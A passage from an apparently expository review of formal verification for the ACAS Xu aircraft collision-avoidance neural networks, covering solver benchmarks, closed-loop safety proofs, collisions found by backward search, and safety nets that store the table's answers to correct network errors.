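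The violation of property 8 was a real error. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table. In that input, the intruder was behind the ownship, both aircraft were flying fast in nearly the same direction, and a long time remained before they would lose vertical separation. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

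### Robustness tests

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, a property that requires no knowledge of aviation. A network is δ-locally robust at an input if changing each input value by up to δ never changes the advisory. They took five arbitrary inputs to one network and tried five values of δ, from 0.01 to 0.1. Three of the inputs were robust at every value tested. The other two were robust at 0.025 but had counterexamples at 0.05. Robustness took much longer to prove for larger values of δ. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1.

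Local robustness is weak evidence that a network behaves correctly, because it doesn't depend on whether the advisory is right. A network that always answered "clear of conflict" would be robust at every input, and a good network must fail the robustness test near every point where its advice should change.

A global version of the test covers all inputs. It gives two copies of the network slightly different inputs and checks whether their scores can differ by more than a set amount. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer restricted to a small region. In 2017, Reluplex could run this test only on small networks.

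### Faster solvers

Some of the same researchers later built Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Many other solvers instead pass the whole input region through the network to calculate which outputs are possible.

The simplest way to do this is interval arithmetic. In the invented question above, x is between −1 and 1, so f₁ and f₂ are each between 0 and 1. That puts y between −1 and 1, and y − x between −2 and 2, although y − x is always 0. The estimate is loose because it ignores how f₁, f₂ and x depend on each other. The tool ReluVal reduces this problem by keeping formulas in terms of the inputs and cutting the region into smaller boxes. For x between 0 and 1, it can record f₁ as x and f₂ as 0, which gives y − x = 0 exactly.

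Star-set methods, used in the tools NNV and nnenum, can track the exact shape of the region. They describe it by linear constraints, transform it layer by layer, and split it in two wherever a ReLU could be either active or inactive. To limit the number of pieces, they can replace the exact shape with a simpler one that contains it.

The tool α,β-CROWN combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. If b is between −1 and 1, then f is at most (b + 1)/2 and at least αb, for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = ½, these lines show that y − x is at most 0.5 in the example. The solver adjusts the slopes to make the bound as tight as it can. In the example, the bound is still too loose to determine whether y − x can reach 0.25. When this happens, the solver splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part. A graphics processor can work on many parts at the same time.

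*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares current solvers. The competition has run every year since 2020. Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 cases: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 prototype networks, and each of the other six on a single network. Solvers have 116 seconds for each case. In 2026, three solvers (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. A deliberately simple solver that calculates bounds but never splits settled 92.

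Property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours and Vibecheck 8.4 seconds. Property 9 took 28 hours in 2017 and 4.8 seconds in 2026. Better hardware is probably not the main reason for the speed-up. Vibecheck had a graphics processor, but nnenum settled property 6 in 36 seconds without one.

The newer solvers also resolved the five cases on which Reluplex had timed out. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks. Property 7 is false. α,β-CROWN took under half a second to find an input for which the network advises a strong turn even though the aircraft won't lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds.

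Most of the 47 violations are not new errors. Of the 47, 39 are violations of property 2. Another six come from applying properties 3 and 4 to three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those networks are used when the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" is a reasonable answer even with an intruder straight ahead. The other two are violations of properties 7 and 8.

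These checks have become routine. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* presents the whole benchmark as a worked example for users of its software. Vibecheck, one of the three tools with a perfect score, is largely the work of an AI system. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it with Claude Code in two months, and it came second overall.

Solvers can also handle far larger networks than these, at least for some questions. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as a prototype network, although some of those cases allow changes to only a few pixels. It proved only 123 of 200 cases for two image-recognition transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many nodes could still be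 in either state across the input region and on which functions the network uses besides ReLU.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

The theory behind Reluplex assumes exact arithmetic, but the program uses floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step. Exact fractions would avoid rounding, but they are usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots. To limit the rounding error, Katz and colleagues measured how much had accumulated after every 5,000 pivots. If it exceeded 10⁻⁶, the program rebuilt its equations from the original ones. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues say that this method increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them.

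Rounding is a bigger problem for proofs than for counterexamples, because a user can test a claimed counterexample by running the network on it but has no similarly quick way to check that none exists.

The published results contain a possible example of such an error. In 2017, Reluplex reported that property 2 was violated on 35 networks and held on one. For the same 36 networks, the 2026 competition results list 34 violations and two proofs, and at least five tools agree on each proof. One of the 35 reported violations was therefore probably wrong, because of rounding or a clerical error, though a small difference in how the competition states the property could also explain the mismatch.

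The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but tools still give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 for nnenum. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. But a clean record doesn't prove that a tool is correct, because some benchmarks would not reveal a false proof. The designers of the transformer benchmark, for example, had removed cases with easily found counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases in that benchmark, when no other tool managed more than 123.

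The organisers also tightened their rules on borderline cases in 2026. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the input region. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Even so, many solvers analyse an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while any computer on an aircraft would run a rounded version. If an advisory wins by only a tiny margin in the proof, rounding could make the aircraft's computer choose a different one.

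A better solution would be for solvers to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and Ladner and colleagues describe it as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Networks for small unmanned aircraft

ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft, has even less memory available. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) describes 50 networks trained on an early sXu table with 121 million grid states. Each network has five hidden layers of 30 nodes. Together the networks take up 792 kB, compared with about 2 GB for the table, and their advisory matches the table's in 94.4% of states.

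The team generated properties from the table instead of writing a few by hand. They grouped neighbouring grid states with the same advisory into boxes and used Marabou to check whether the network gave that advisory throughout each box, including between grid points. This is more informative than the earlier robustness tests because the correct answer comes from the table. If Marabou found a counterexample, the program divided the box into smaller ones and checked those, until it had isolated the faulty parts. It then calculated what share of the original box was free of errors.

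A typical network needed about 70,000 boxes, so the team checked a random sample of about 1%, or 36,375 boxes across 45 networks. They left out five networks whose training data contained only the advisory "clear of conflict". Half of the checks took three seconds or less. In the median network, 99.66% of the sampled volume was free of errors. The figure was above 95% for 41 of the 45 networks, but 67.03% for the worst.

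These percentages probably overstate how well the networks match the table overall, because the boxes leave out the gaps between neighbouring groups of states, where the advice changes and a network is most likely to be wrong. The boxes also leave out some areas far from any such change.

Every network had counterexamples, so Irfan and colleagues then examined whether these errors could lead to a near mid-air collision. An aircraft receives a new advisory every second, so later advice may correct an earlier mistake. The team divided the possible positions and headings into small cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. They then used the equations of motion to calculate every cell the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeated this as the time to loss of vertical separation counted down from 100 seconds to zero.

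The result was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million the calculation proved that the aircraft would be at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they lost vertical separation, twice the 500 feet needed to avoid a near mid-air collision. The same method guaranteed only 781 feet for the table.

The proof covers one pair of constant speeds, 186 feet per second for the ownship and 142 for the intruder. It also assumes that the intruder flies straight and that the ownship turns at exactly the modelled rate. The listed rate for a strong turn is 3.5 degrees per second, which may be a misprint, since the advisory calls for 3. When the team allowed each aircraft's turn rate to vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation fell to 819 feet for the networks and 410 for the table. At 0.2 degrees per second, it was 475 feet for the networks and 280 for the table, so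 the method could no longer prove either one safe. Both may still be safe, because the calculation includes some positions that the aircraft could never reach.

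## Do the proved properties keep aircraft apart?

Each of the ten properties concerns a single evaluation of one network, but avoiding a collision can take a series of advisories over a minute or more, possibly from several of the 45 networks. Later advisories may correct a wrong one, and advisories that are each reasonable may still end in a collision.

Property 3, which Katz and colleagues proved on 42 networks, rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The aircraft it covers are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that these aircraft are less than a second from colliding. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 20 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude,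 no advisory can then prevent a near mid-air collision.

A controller's decision can make a collision unavoidable before it happens. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is already going too fast to stop. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the controller and the vehicle's motion together.

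### Following every flight forwards

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) proved closed-loop safety for HCAS, the simplified horizontal system. Irfan and colleagues later applied the same cell-by-cell method to small unmanned aircraft, as described in the previous section.

The HCAS analysis used 74.1 million cells and 40 networks. ReluVal took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time to find the advisories possible in each cell. The team then assumed the intruder could be in any cell 80 seconds before the loss of vertical separation, and traced second by second which cells it could reach. At each step they added the cells at the edge of sensor range, where a new intruder might appear.

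The aircraft stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation. That set contains no near mid-air collision, so the proof holds for any length of time.

The method assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, so a failed proof may be a false alarm.

The HCAS proof holds only if the ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship turns at exactly the modelled rate. For a strong turn, that rate is 3.5 degrees per second, which Irfan and colleagues also list, although the average for a strong HCAS turn is 3. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the turn rates vary slightly, the proof failed. They then retrained the networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerts. The new networks tolerated variations of 0.2 degrees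 per second but alerted more often.

The proof also failed when both aircraft had the same speed, and when the measured position could be wrong by up to 5% of the distance. With that much sensor error, ReluVal took about 100 times as long, and in many cells it couldn't rule out either a strong left or a strong right turn. The analysis then had to allow for the possibility that the system would keep reversing its advice until the aircraft met.

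The team tested pilot delay only on VCAS, the vertical system. With a three-second delay, the analysis found possible near mid-air collisions. For example, the system might advise a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier climb instruction. Once the ownship had climbed past the intruder, the system would reverse its advice, and the pilot would again respond too late. Preventing the system from reversing its advice a second time restored the proof.

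When there was no delay, the VCAS networks were provably safe against intruders in level flight, even though they gave the table's advisory only 94.9% of the time. A network can therefore be safe in this sense without always matching its table.

### Ten selected encounters

HCAS networks have five hidden layers of 25 nodes and take no speeds as inputs. The prototype ACAS Xu networks are larger and must handle a wide range of speeds. In a later article, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, involving five of the 45 networks. Speeds and headings were fixed, and both aircraft started on a collision course. The ownship's starting position could vary by up to 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other.

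Two tools that use star sets, NNV and nnenum, found the ownship safe in all ten encounters. In the two tail chases, the ownship turned left from some starting positions and right from others, so the tools had to split the set of positions and follow each part separately. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took about 39 hours.

The two tools modelled the aircraft's motion differently, and in two encounters they predicted different advisories at one step. In simulations of the one in which the intruder chases the ownship, the ownship's position differed by an average of 243 feet in one direction. The nnenum tool also approximates the motion with locally linear equations. The article supports this approximation by comparing the results with simulations, which is weaker evidence than a strict bound on the error. Both tools assumed a new advisory every two seconds instead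 of every second.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say the ten encounters do not cover the whole state space. None of the encounters has a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder, which turned out to be the most dangerous combination.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to cover every speed and direction, using two ideas to make this feasible.

The first was to round the state before running the network. Positions fell into squares 500 feet wide, speeds into steps of 100 feet per second and headings into steps of 1.5 degrees. The program finds the advisory for a rounded state by running the network, so it needs no solver and the size of the network hardly matters.

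The second was to start from the collisions and work backwards. The circle in which a near mid-air collision occurs has a radius of 500 feet, and its area is about one 15,000th of the area within the system's range of 60,760 feet. Bak and Tran divided the possible collisions as follows:

| Feature of the collision | Number of parts |
|---|---|
| Position within the circle | 4 |
| Ownship speed, 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 11 |
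| Intruder speed, 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| Ownship heading | 240 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |
| Vertical motion: same altitude throughout, or converging | 2 |
| **Total combinations** | **1,267,200** |

In one of the collisions found, the aircraft end up 254 feet apart while the ownship is making a strong right turn. Undoing one second of that turn puts them about 1,300 feet apart. The program lists the rounded states in that region and runs the networks on each. If no network advises a strong right turn there, the collision cannot happen in this way. If one does, the program goes back another second from that state. It continues until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. If the search reaches that distance, it has found a complete path from a normal starting point to a collision.

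Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so the program replays it with the original networks and unrounded values. If the aircraft stay apart, the program halves one of the step sizes and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original system. A proof that the rounded system is safe does not prove that the original system is safe.

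The assumptions favour the system: its sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute.

### Four collisions

Bak and Tran describe four of these collisions in detail. With the starting values they list, the closest-approach formula from the section on training gives how close the two aircraft would have come if neither had turned.

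| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Separation if both fly straight | Separation with the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 493 ft | 309 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | About 4,250 ft | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship, different altitudes | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | About 56,000 ft when vertical separation is lost | 499 ft |
| Slower intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 75 ft | Under 500 ft |

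In the tail chase, the intruder approaches from behind and would pass well clear. When it is about 54,500 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn and keeps the ownship turning right for the next 54 seconds, which brings the ownship back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran base their criticism of the usual risk measure on this case.

The networks also seem to have caused the collision with the fast ownship. Without their advice, the aircraft would have been miles apart by the time they lost vertical separation. The networks turned the ownship right for 70 seconds and brought it just inside the 500-foot limit.

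In the crossing encounter, the system advises a right turn almost as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest increasing the range so that the turn can start earlier, but its direction appears to be the bigger problem. Under the same equations of motion, a steady weak left turn from the same moment would have kept the aircraft more than 2,700 feet apart.

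In the last encounter, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its measured direction, one of the network's inputs, jumps from −180 to 180 degrees even though the physical situation has barely changed. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

### Where the rounded system is safe

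Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They halved the position and speed steps and proved the rounded system safe against intruders at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the search found the fast-ownship collision in the table.

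The proof applies only to the rounded system, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Since the proof covers every starting position, it would probably catch a slightly shifted version of such a flight, but it is not guaranteed to.

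Bak and Tran also tested the prototype networks at the two fixed speeds from the HCAS study and proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds. That is at most about two hours of processor time, even if all 128 processors were busy throughout, compared with 227 hours for HCAS. The HCAS result is stronger in one respect, because it covers the networks without rounding.

### Proof and simulation

For comparison, Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another 150 million with them converging vertically. They grouped the runs into batches of 1.5 million, the number of encounters in the first round of tests by Julian and colleagues.

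When the aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions, so ordinary simulation would have revealed that the networks were unsafe. When the aircraft converged vertically, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, and about 93% of batches that size would contain none.

The simulated collisions at the same altitude mostly involved a slow ownship, at 133 feet per second on average, and a fast intruder, at 998. The paper's text states the opposite, but its figures are clear. The fastest ownship in these collisions flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 882. With vertical convergence, the corresponding speeds were 343 and 964. The paper gives 927.6 feet per second as the slowest intruder speed in a simulated collision, but this is incompatible with the mean and standard deviation it reports.

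These collision rates do not estimate the risk in real traffic, because the simulations drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range, which put many of the aircraft on courses that would never meet. Julian and colleagues used encounters that were mostly near misses and included sensor noise, which is partly why their rates were higher.

Slides by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, show that a network's average performance can be a poor guide to whether it can be proved safe. They trained a small network to avoid an intruder that was trying to hit it, in a simplified vertical game. In about 185,000 cells of the state space, the right action would guarantee escape but a wrong one might not. They could prove the network safe in only 21,400 of these cells, and more than 90% of the rest contained a counterexample.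 But only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered any of the 185,000 cells.

### How serious are these failures?

The networks are early prototypes, as the title of Bak and Tran's paper states. We can infer little from its results about the certified system, which uses tables, or about networks trained on later tables. The results give more reason to doubt that the ten properties were good evidence of safety, because Katz and colleagues had proved most of those properties on the same networks.

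Some of the speeds are also unrealistic. Christensen and colleagues put the top speed for ACAS Xu at 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, and the intruder is faster than that in three of the four encounters, though still within the range the prototype networks were trained on. The fourth encounter is more ordinary, with an ownship at 66 knots and an intruder at 231.

The intruders' greater speed does not excuse the system in these four encounters either. The intruders fly straight, and the ownship has plenty of time to leave their path. In two of the encounters it only had to keep going straight. No system can escape every faster aircraft that gives chase, though, and Julian and Kochenderfer say that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder that is at least as manoeuvrable as the ownship.

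The usual risk measure, which compares collisions with and without the system, is a better defence. A system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one makes flying safer overall, and a single counterexample doesn't show that the system does more harm than good. But an average doesn't settle whether a known failure is acceptable. The tail chase happens even with perfect sensors and exact compliance with the advisories, so the designers can reproduce it exactly and try to fix it.

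### Would the table fail too?

The networks might have learned these mistakes from the table, but there appears to be no published test of the table in the same encounters. The table also had near mid-air collisions in simulations by Julian and colleagues, but sensor noise in those simulations may have caused some of them.

The limited evidence is mixed. For small unmanned aircraft, Irfan and colleagues could guarantee less separation with the table than with the networks. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, note that earlier researchers had found the original ACAS X design unsafe. But the jump from −180 to 180 degrees should not affect a table that stores the same scores at both angles, so the fourth collision would be a fault of the networks.

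Anyone with the prototype table could run the test fairly easily. The starting values are public, so a researcher could simulate the four encounters using the table's advisories. The backward search would also work, because it only needs the advisory for each state. Testing one of the later tables would be useful too, but it could not show whether the prototype networks inherited their errors from the prototype table.

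### Later closed-loop results

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) turned the problem into eight benchmarks for other researchers. The easiest vary one aspect of the encounter, such as the intruder's heading, while the hardest varies the intruder's position and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The proposal also includes harder variants with turning intruders, sensor noise, delays of up to a quarter of a second and a detailed model of an F-16.

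One million simulations of the hardest benchmark at the same altitude produced 8 collisions, a rate of 0.0008%. When the intruder turned steadily, the rate rose to between 0.04% and 0.06%. (The captions give these figures as collisions per million, but the column headings give them as percentages, which fits the rate of about 11 per million that Bak and Tran found.) Sheikhi and Bak thought full verification was beyond the tools of 2023. Since the simulations had already found collisions, no tool could prove the whole range safe, and the remaining task is to find which parts are safe.

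Teuber and colleagues showed how a property of single advisories can guarantee safety over time. They started with rules for vertical manoeuvres that earlier researchers had used the equations of motion to prove safe for an unlimited time, then checked whether a set of VCAS networks always obeyed those rules. The earlier proof applies to any network that does, without simulating the flight second by second. The ten ACAS Xu properties offer no such guarantee because nobody derived them from a proof about the aircraft's motion.

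For intruders in level flight, the networks passed for two of the eight previous advisories tested, "do not climb" and "do not descend". For the other six, the analysis found avoidable collisions. In one, the ownship has been told to climb, the network then tells it to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The analysis left out clear-of-conflict advisories.

This result does not necessarily contradict the 2019 VCAS proof, because the two studies analysed different networks (one with six hidden layers of 45 nodes, the other with five of 25) and started from different states. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from the moment the system became active. Teuber and colleagues considered every state from which the rules could still guarantee an escape, which may include combinations of position and previous advisory that the system would never produce.

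Research since then has mostly concerned other controllers. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine forward and backward analysis, and note that researchers have studied backward analysis far less, partly because it scales poorly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents another method, and its test problems include a cruise control network with five layers of 20 nodes and another controller with two layers of 25. Each of these controllers is a single small network, whereas ACAS Xu switches between 45 larger ones.

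Kresse and colleagues repair controllers when a closed-loop proof fails. Retraining may fix one failure and introduce others, so their method changes the controller only where necessary. When the forward analysis reaches an unsafe state, the program looks for a different action at the previous step. If none works, it goes back another step. Once it finds an action that leads to safety, it changes the controller's output in that cell and repeats the analysis. The method repaired controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a simulated car. However, the method requires a controller that gives a single action throughout each cell, which an ACAS Xu network does only if the system rounds its inputs first.

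## Can a network be made to match the table everywhere?

Engineers can correct an ACAS Xu network without following any flights, because the score table already gives the right advisory in every grid state. They find the states where the network disagrees with the table, store the table's answers for those states, and use the stored answers in flight. Even a poor network can then be part of a system that always gives the table's advisory, although a worse network requires more stored answers.

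The idea comes from *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Damour and colleagues objected that the ten properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard. The table is part of that standard, so they used it as the requirement and did not address whether the table is correct.

### Checking the network box by box

The method divides the input space into boxes with edges at neighbouring grid values. If the inputs are distance, direction and heading, a box has eight corners, and each corner is a grid state with an advisory in the table. The network passes the test in a box if every advisory it can give there is one that the table gives at some corner. For example, if the table gives strong right at all eight corners, the network must give strong right throughout the box. If the table gives strong right at six corners and weak right at two, the network may give either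 anywhere in the box, but nothing else. The table gives the same advisory at every corner in 87% of the boxes.

Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, a tool that calculates bounds on a network's outputs. DeepPoly is fast, but its bounds are loose, so it can confirm that a box passes but can't show that one fails. They then ran two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes it left undecided. The safety net covers every box that failed or was still undecided, so an undecided box takes up memory but does not weaken the guarantee.

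In flight, a check module first tests whether the current state lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the system uses the table's answer. Otherwise it runs the network.

For a single value of τ, the full range of speeds gives about 36.8 million boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by fixing the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, with τ at zero, so their proofs cover only this slice of the state space. The number of boxes falls by a factor of 121 (11 × 11) because the 12 grid values for each speed leave 11 intervals. They argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time and that the advisories are similar when the aircraft fly more slowly. The worst-case claim is doubtful for the prototype networks, since the most dangerous encounters that Bak and Tran found involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder.

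DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each set of networks, and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly quickly settled boxes where one advisory scored far better than the rest. Most of the difficult boxes were in areas where the system orders a turn.

Each box takes 24 bytes to record, because the system stores a lower and an upper limit for each of the three inputs. Damour and colleagues report a total of 974 kB for the prototype networks, or about 40,600 boxes, and totals of 4.1 kB and 4.0 kB for two sets of networks that they trained. These totals cover only the limits, and storing the table's answers inside the boxes takes extra space.

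The two small totals are hard to believe because they imply that only about 170 of the 304,000 boxes failed. Christensen and colleagues quote 162 kB and 39 kB for the same study, which would mean about 6,750 and 1,600 boxes. Later results, in the slides *CertifAI* (2023), had even more failures. The slides are from ANITI, a research institute in Toulouse whose team includes two of the paper's authors.

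| Networks | Boxes proved, fixed speeds | Time | Boxes proved, all speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 84% | 5 days | – | Over a year |
| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| "Corner" | 90% | 32 hours | – | Over a month |
| "Deellip" | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The names in quotation marks come from the slides. Adversarial training means training a network on deliberately difficult inputs. "Deellip" probably refers to deel-lip, a software library for building networks whose outputs can't change too steeply, which would explain why the proofs were so much faster.

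With all speeds included, the share of boxes proved barely changes, but far more boxes are left unproved, about 2.4 million for the "adversarial" networks. A box with five inputs needs ten limits, or 40 bytes, so the limits alone would take about 97 MB. Boniol and colleagues quote a figure of the same order, about 65 MB for the networks and safety net together, from a 2023 thesis by Arthur Clavière that also fixed one of the table's parameters. The safety net seemed negligible in size for one pair of speeds, but for all speeds it could use most of the 120 MB available on older aircraft computers, and it would cover only one value of τ.

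### Checking every grid state

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS without a solver. They ran each network on every grid state, compared its advisory with the table's, and stored the correct advisory wherever the two differed. Some of them had proposed this approach in 2024. In the 2026 study, the team measured how much memory the approach needs and released the networks and code.

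The networks were trained and tested on the same data, which is legitimate here because the aim is to memorise the table. The test covers every input the network will receive in use, but only because the system first rounds each measurement to the nearest grid value. Without rounding, the network would receive inputs between the grid points, and the test would not show how it responds to them.

The team tried networks with two to seven hidden layers of 25 to 200 nodes and three activation functions, and trained each version five times. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 nodes worked best. Networks using ReLU made fewer errors than those using two newer activation functions that often do better on other tasks. The researchers suggest that ReLU's sharp corners suit a table whose advice changes abruptly.

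The choice of training target made a bigger difference. Networks trained to predict only the best advisory typically made at most a tenth as many errors as networks trained to reproduce all the scores, and the gap was especially large for small networks. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but Christensen and colleagues point out that the earlier study trained only one network shape to predict the advisory, and that this was a wide shape designed for predicting scores.

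However, a network that only names the best advisory doesn't supply the scores that ACAS Xu needs to handle noisy sensors and several intruders.

The final systems had these sizes:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers | 3 of 100 nodes | 5 of 100 nodes |
| Grid states per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| States where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
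| Size of stored answers | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The HCAS total is easy to check. Forty networks with 53,792 states each give 2,151,680 states, and the networks are wrong in 0.35% of them, or about 7,500. Storing an answer for each of these takes about 210 bytes, or roughly 1.5 MiB in all. Adding 3.22 MiB for the networks gives the total in the table, apart from rounding.

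Most of those 210 bytes are overhead from the search structure that holds the answers. An entry needs only three four-byte coordinates and one byte for the advisory, 13 bytes in all. A VCAS entry has four coordinates and needs 17 bytes, but takes about 280 in the released version. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would shrink the whole VCAS system to about 20 MiB.

In the trials, the typical VCAS network made 10 to 100 times fewer errors than the typical HCAS network. Christensen and colleagues think HCAS is harder to learn partly because its two angles jump from 180 to −180 degrees, and they suggest using the sine and cosine of each angle as inputs instead. In the final systems, however, the VCAS networks have the higher error rate. The trial figures are medians and the final ones are averages, so a few poor networks among the nine for VCAS could explain the reversal.

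### How much memory does this save?

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB of memory that they say the ACAS Xu table needs. The HCAS system is almost a thousand times smaller than that, and the VCAS system is about 18 times smaller. They note that a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, so both would fit.

But HCAS and VCAS are simplified systems with much smaller tables of their own. At four bytes per score, the HCAS table would take up about 41 MiB and the VCAS table about 1,250 MiB. The networks and their safety nets together take up about a ninth as much space as the table for HCAS and about a sixth as much for VCAS.

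Even that saving doesn't require the networks. Since the system rounds its inputs and uses only the best advisory, it could store that advisory for every grid state in a fixed order. At one byte per state, this list would take 2.05 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. It would give the same answers as the networks with their safety nets, in less memory. The HCAS networks alone are larger than the HCAS list. The compact format would bring VCAS below 34.8 MiB, but storing two advisories in each byte would also halve the list.

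The study therefore shows that the method works, but not that these two systems need it. A network could still be worthwhile for a much larger table, if it makes few enough errors.

### Rounding the inputs of any network

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) presents the rounding step as a general method. If f is the network and q is a function that rounds an input x to a grid, the system computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x), so only finitely many inputs can reach the network. An engineer can then prove that the output meets a condition throughout a region by checking the network's output at every grid state to which an input in that region can round. Bak and Tran used the same idea when they worked backwards from collisions.

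Jia and Rinard wanted to test this on the original ACAS Xu table, but its developers said regulations prevented them from sharing it. Jia and Rinard instead extended the open-source HCAS software to four speeds for each aircraft, which gave 860,672 grid states for each network. They trained two networks on the resulting table and used each to check property 9, which requires a strong left turn away from a nearby intruder.

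| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 50 nodes | 7 of 100 nodes |
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| Property 9 with ReluVal | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Property 9 on 60 grid states | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 grid states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took about 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, whereas running the network on every grid state took about twice as long. After one full run, an engineer can check any number of properties against the saved outputs. But ReluVal solves a harder problem, because it checks the network on unrounded inputs.

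The 60 states in the table appear to be only the grid points inside the region that property 9 describes. The region extends to a direction of −0.4 radians, which falls between the grid values −0.314 and −0.471 and is closer to −0.471, a value outside the region. By Jia and Rinard's definition, the check should also include the states at −0.471, for a total of 90. Adding them has almost no effect on the running time, and the full run covers them anyway, but the omission shows how easily a check can miss states at the edge of a region.

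Running the network also avoids the solver's rounding errors, which can lead to a false proof. The test can use the same program and processor as the aircraft, so it includes any errors the aircraft's computer makes. A test on a different machine is weaker evidence, because a small difference in arithmetic could change the result where two advisories have nearly equal scores.

The method suits networks with few inputs, since each extra input multiplies the number of grid states. With 40 values per input, three inputs give 64,000 states and five give about 100 million. Ten would give about 10¹⁶, and at the speed of the small network above, one processor would need about 150 years to run the network on all of them. When some inputs are closely related, engineers can reduce the number of states by rounding those inputs together and leaving out combinations that never occur, but the reduction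 is limited.

### Points and regions

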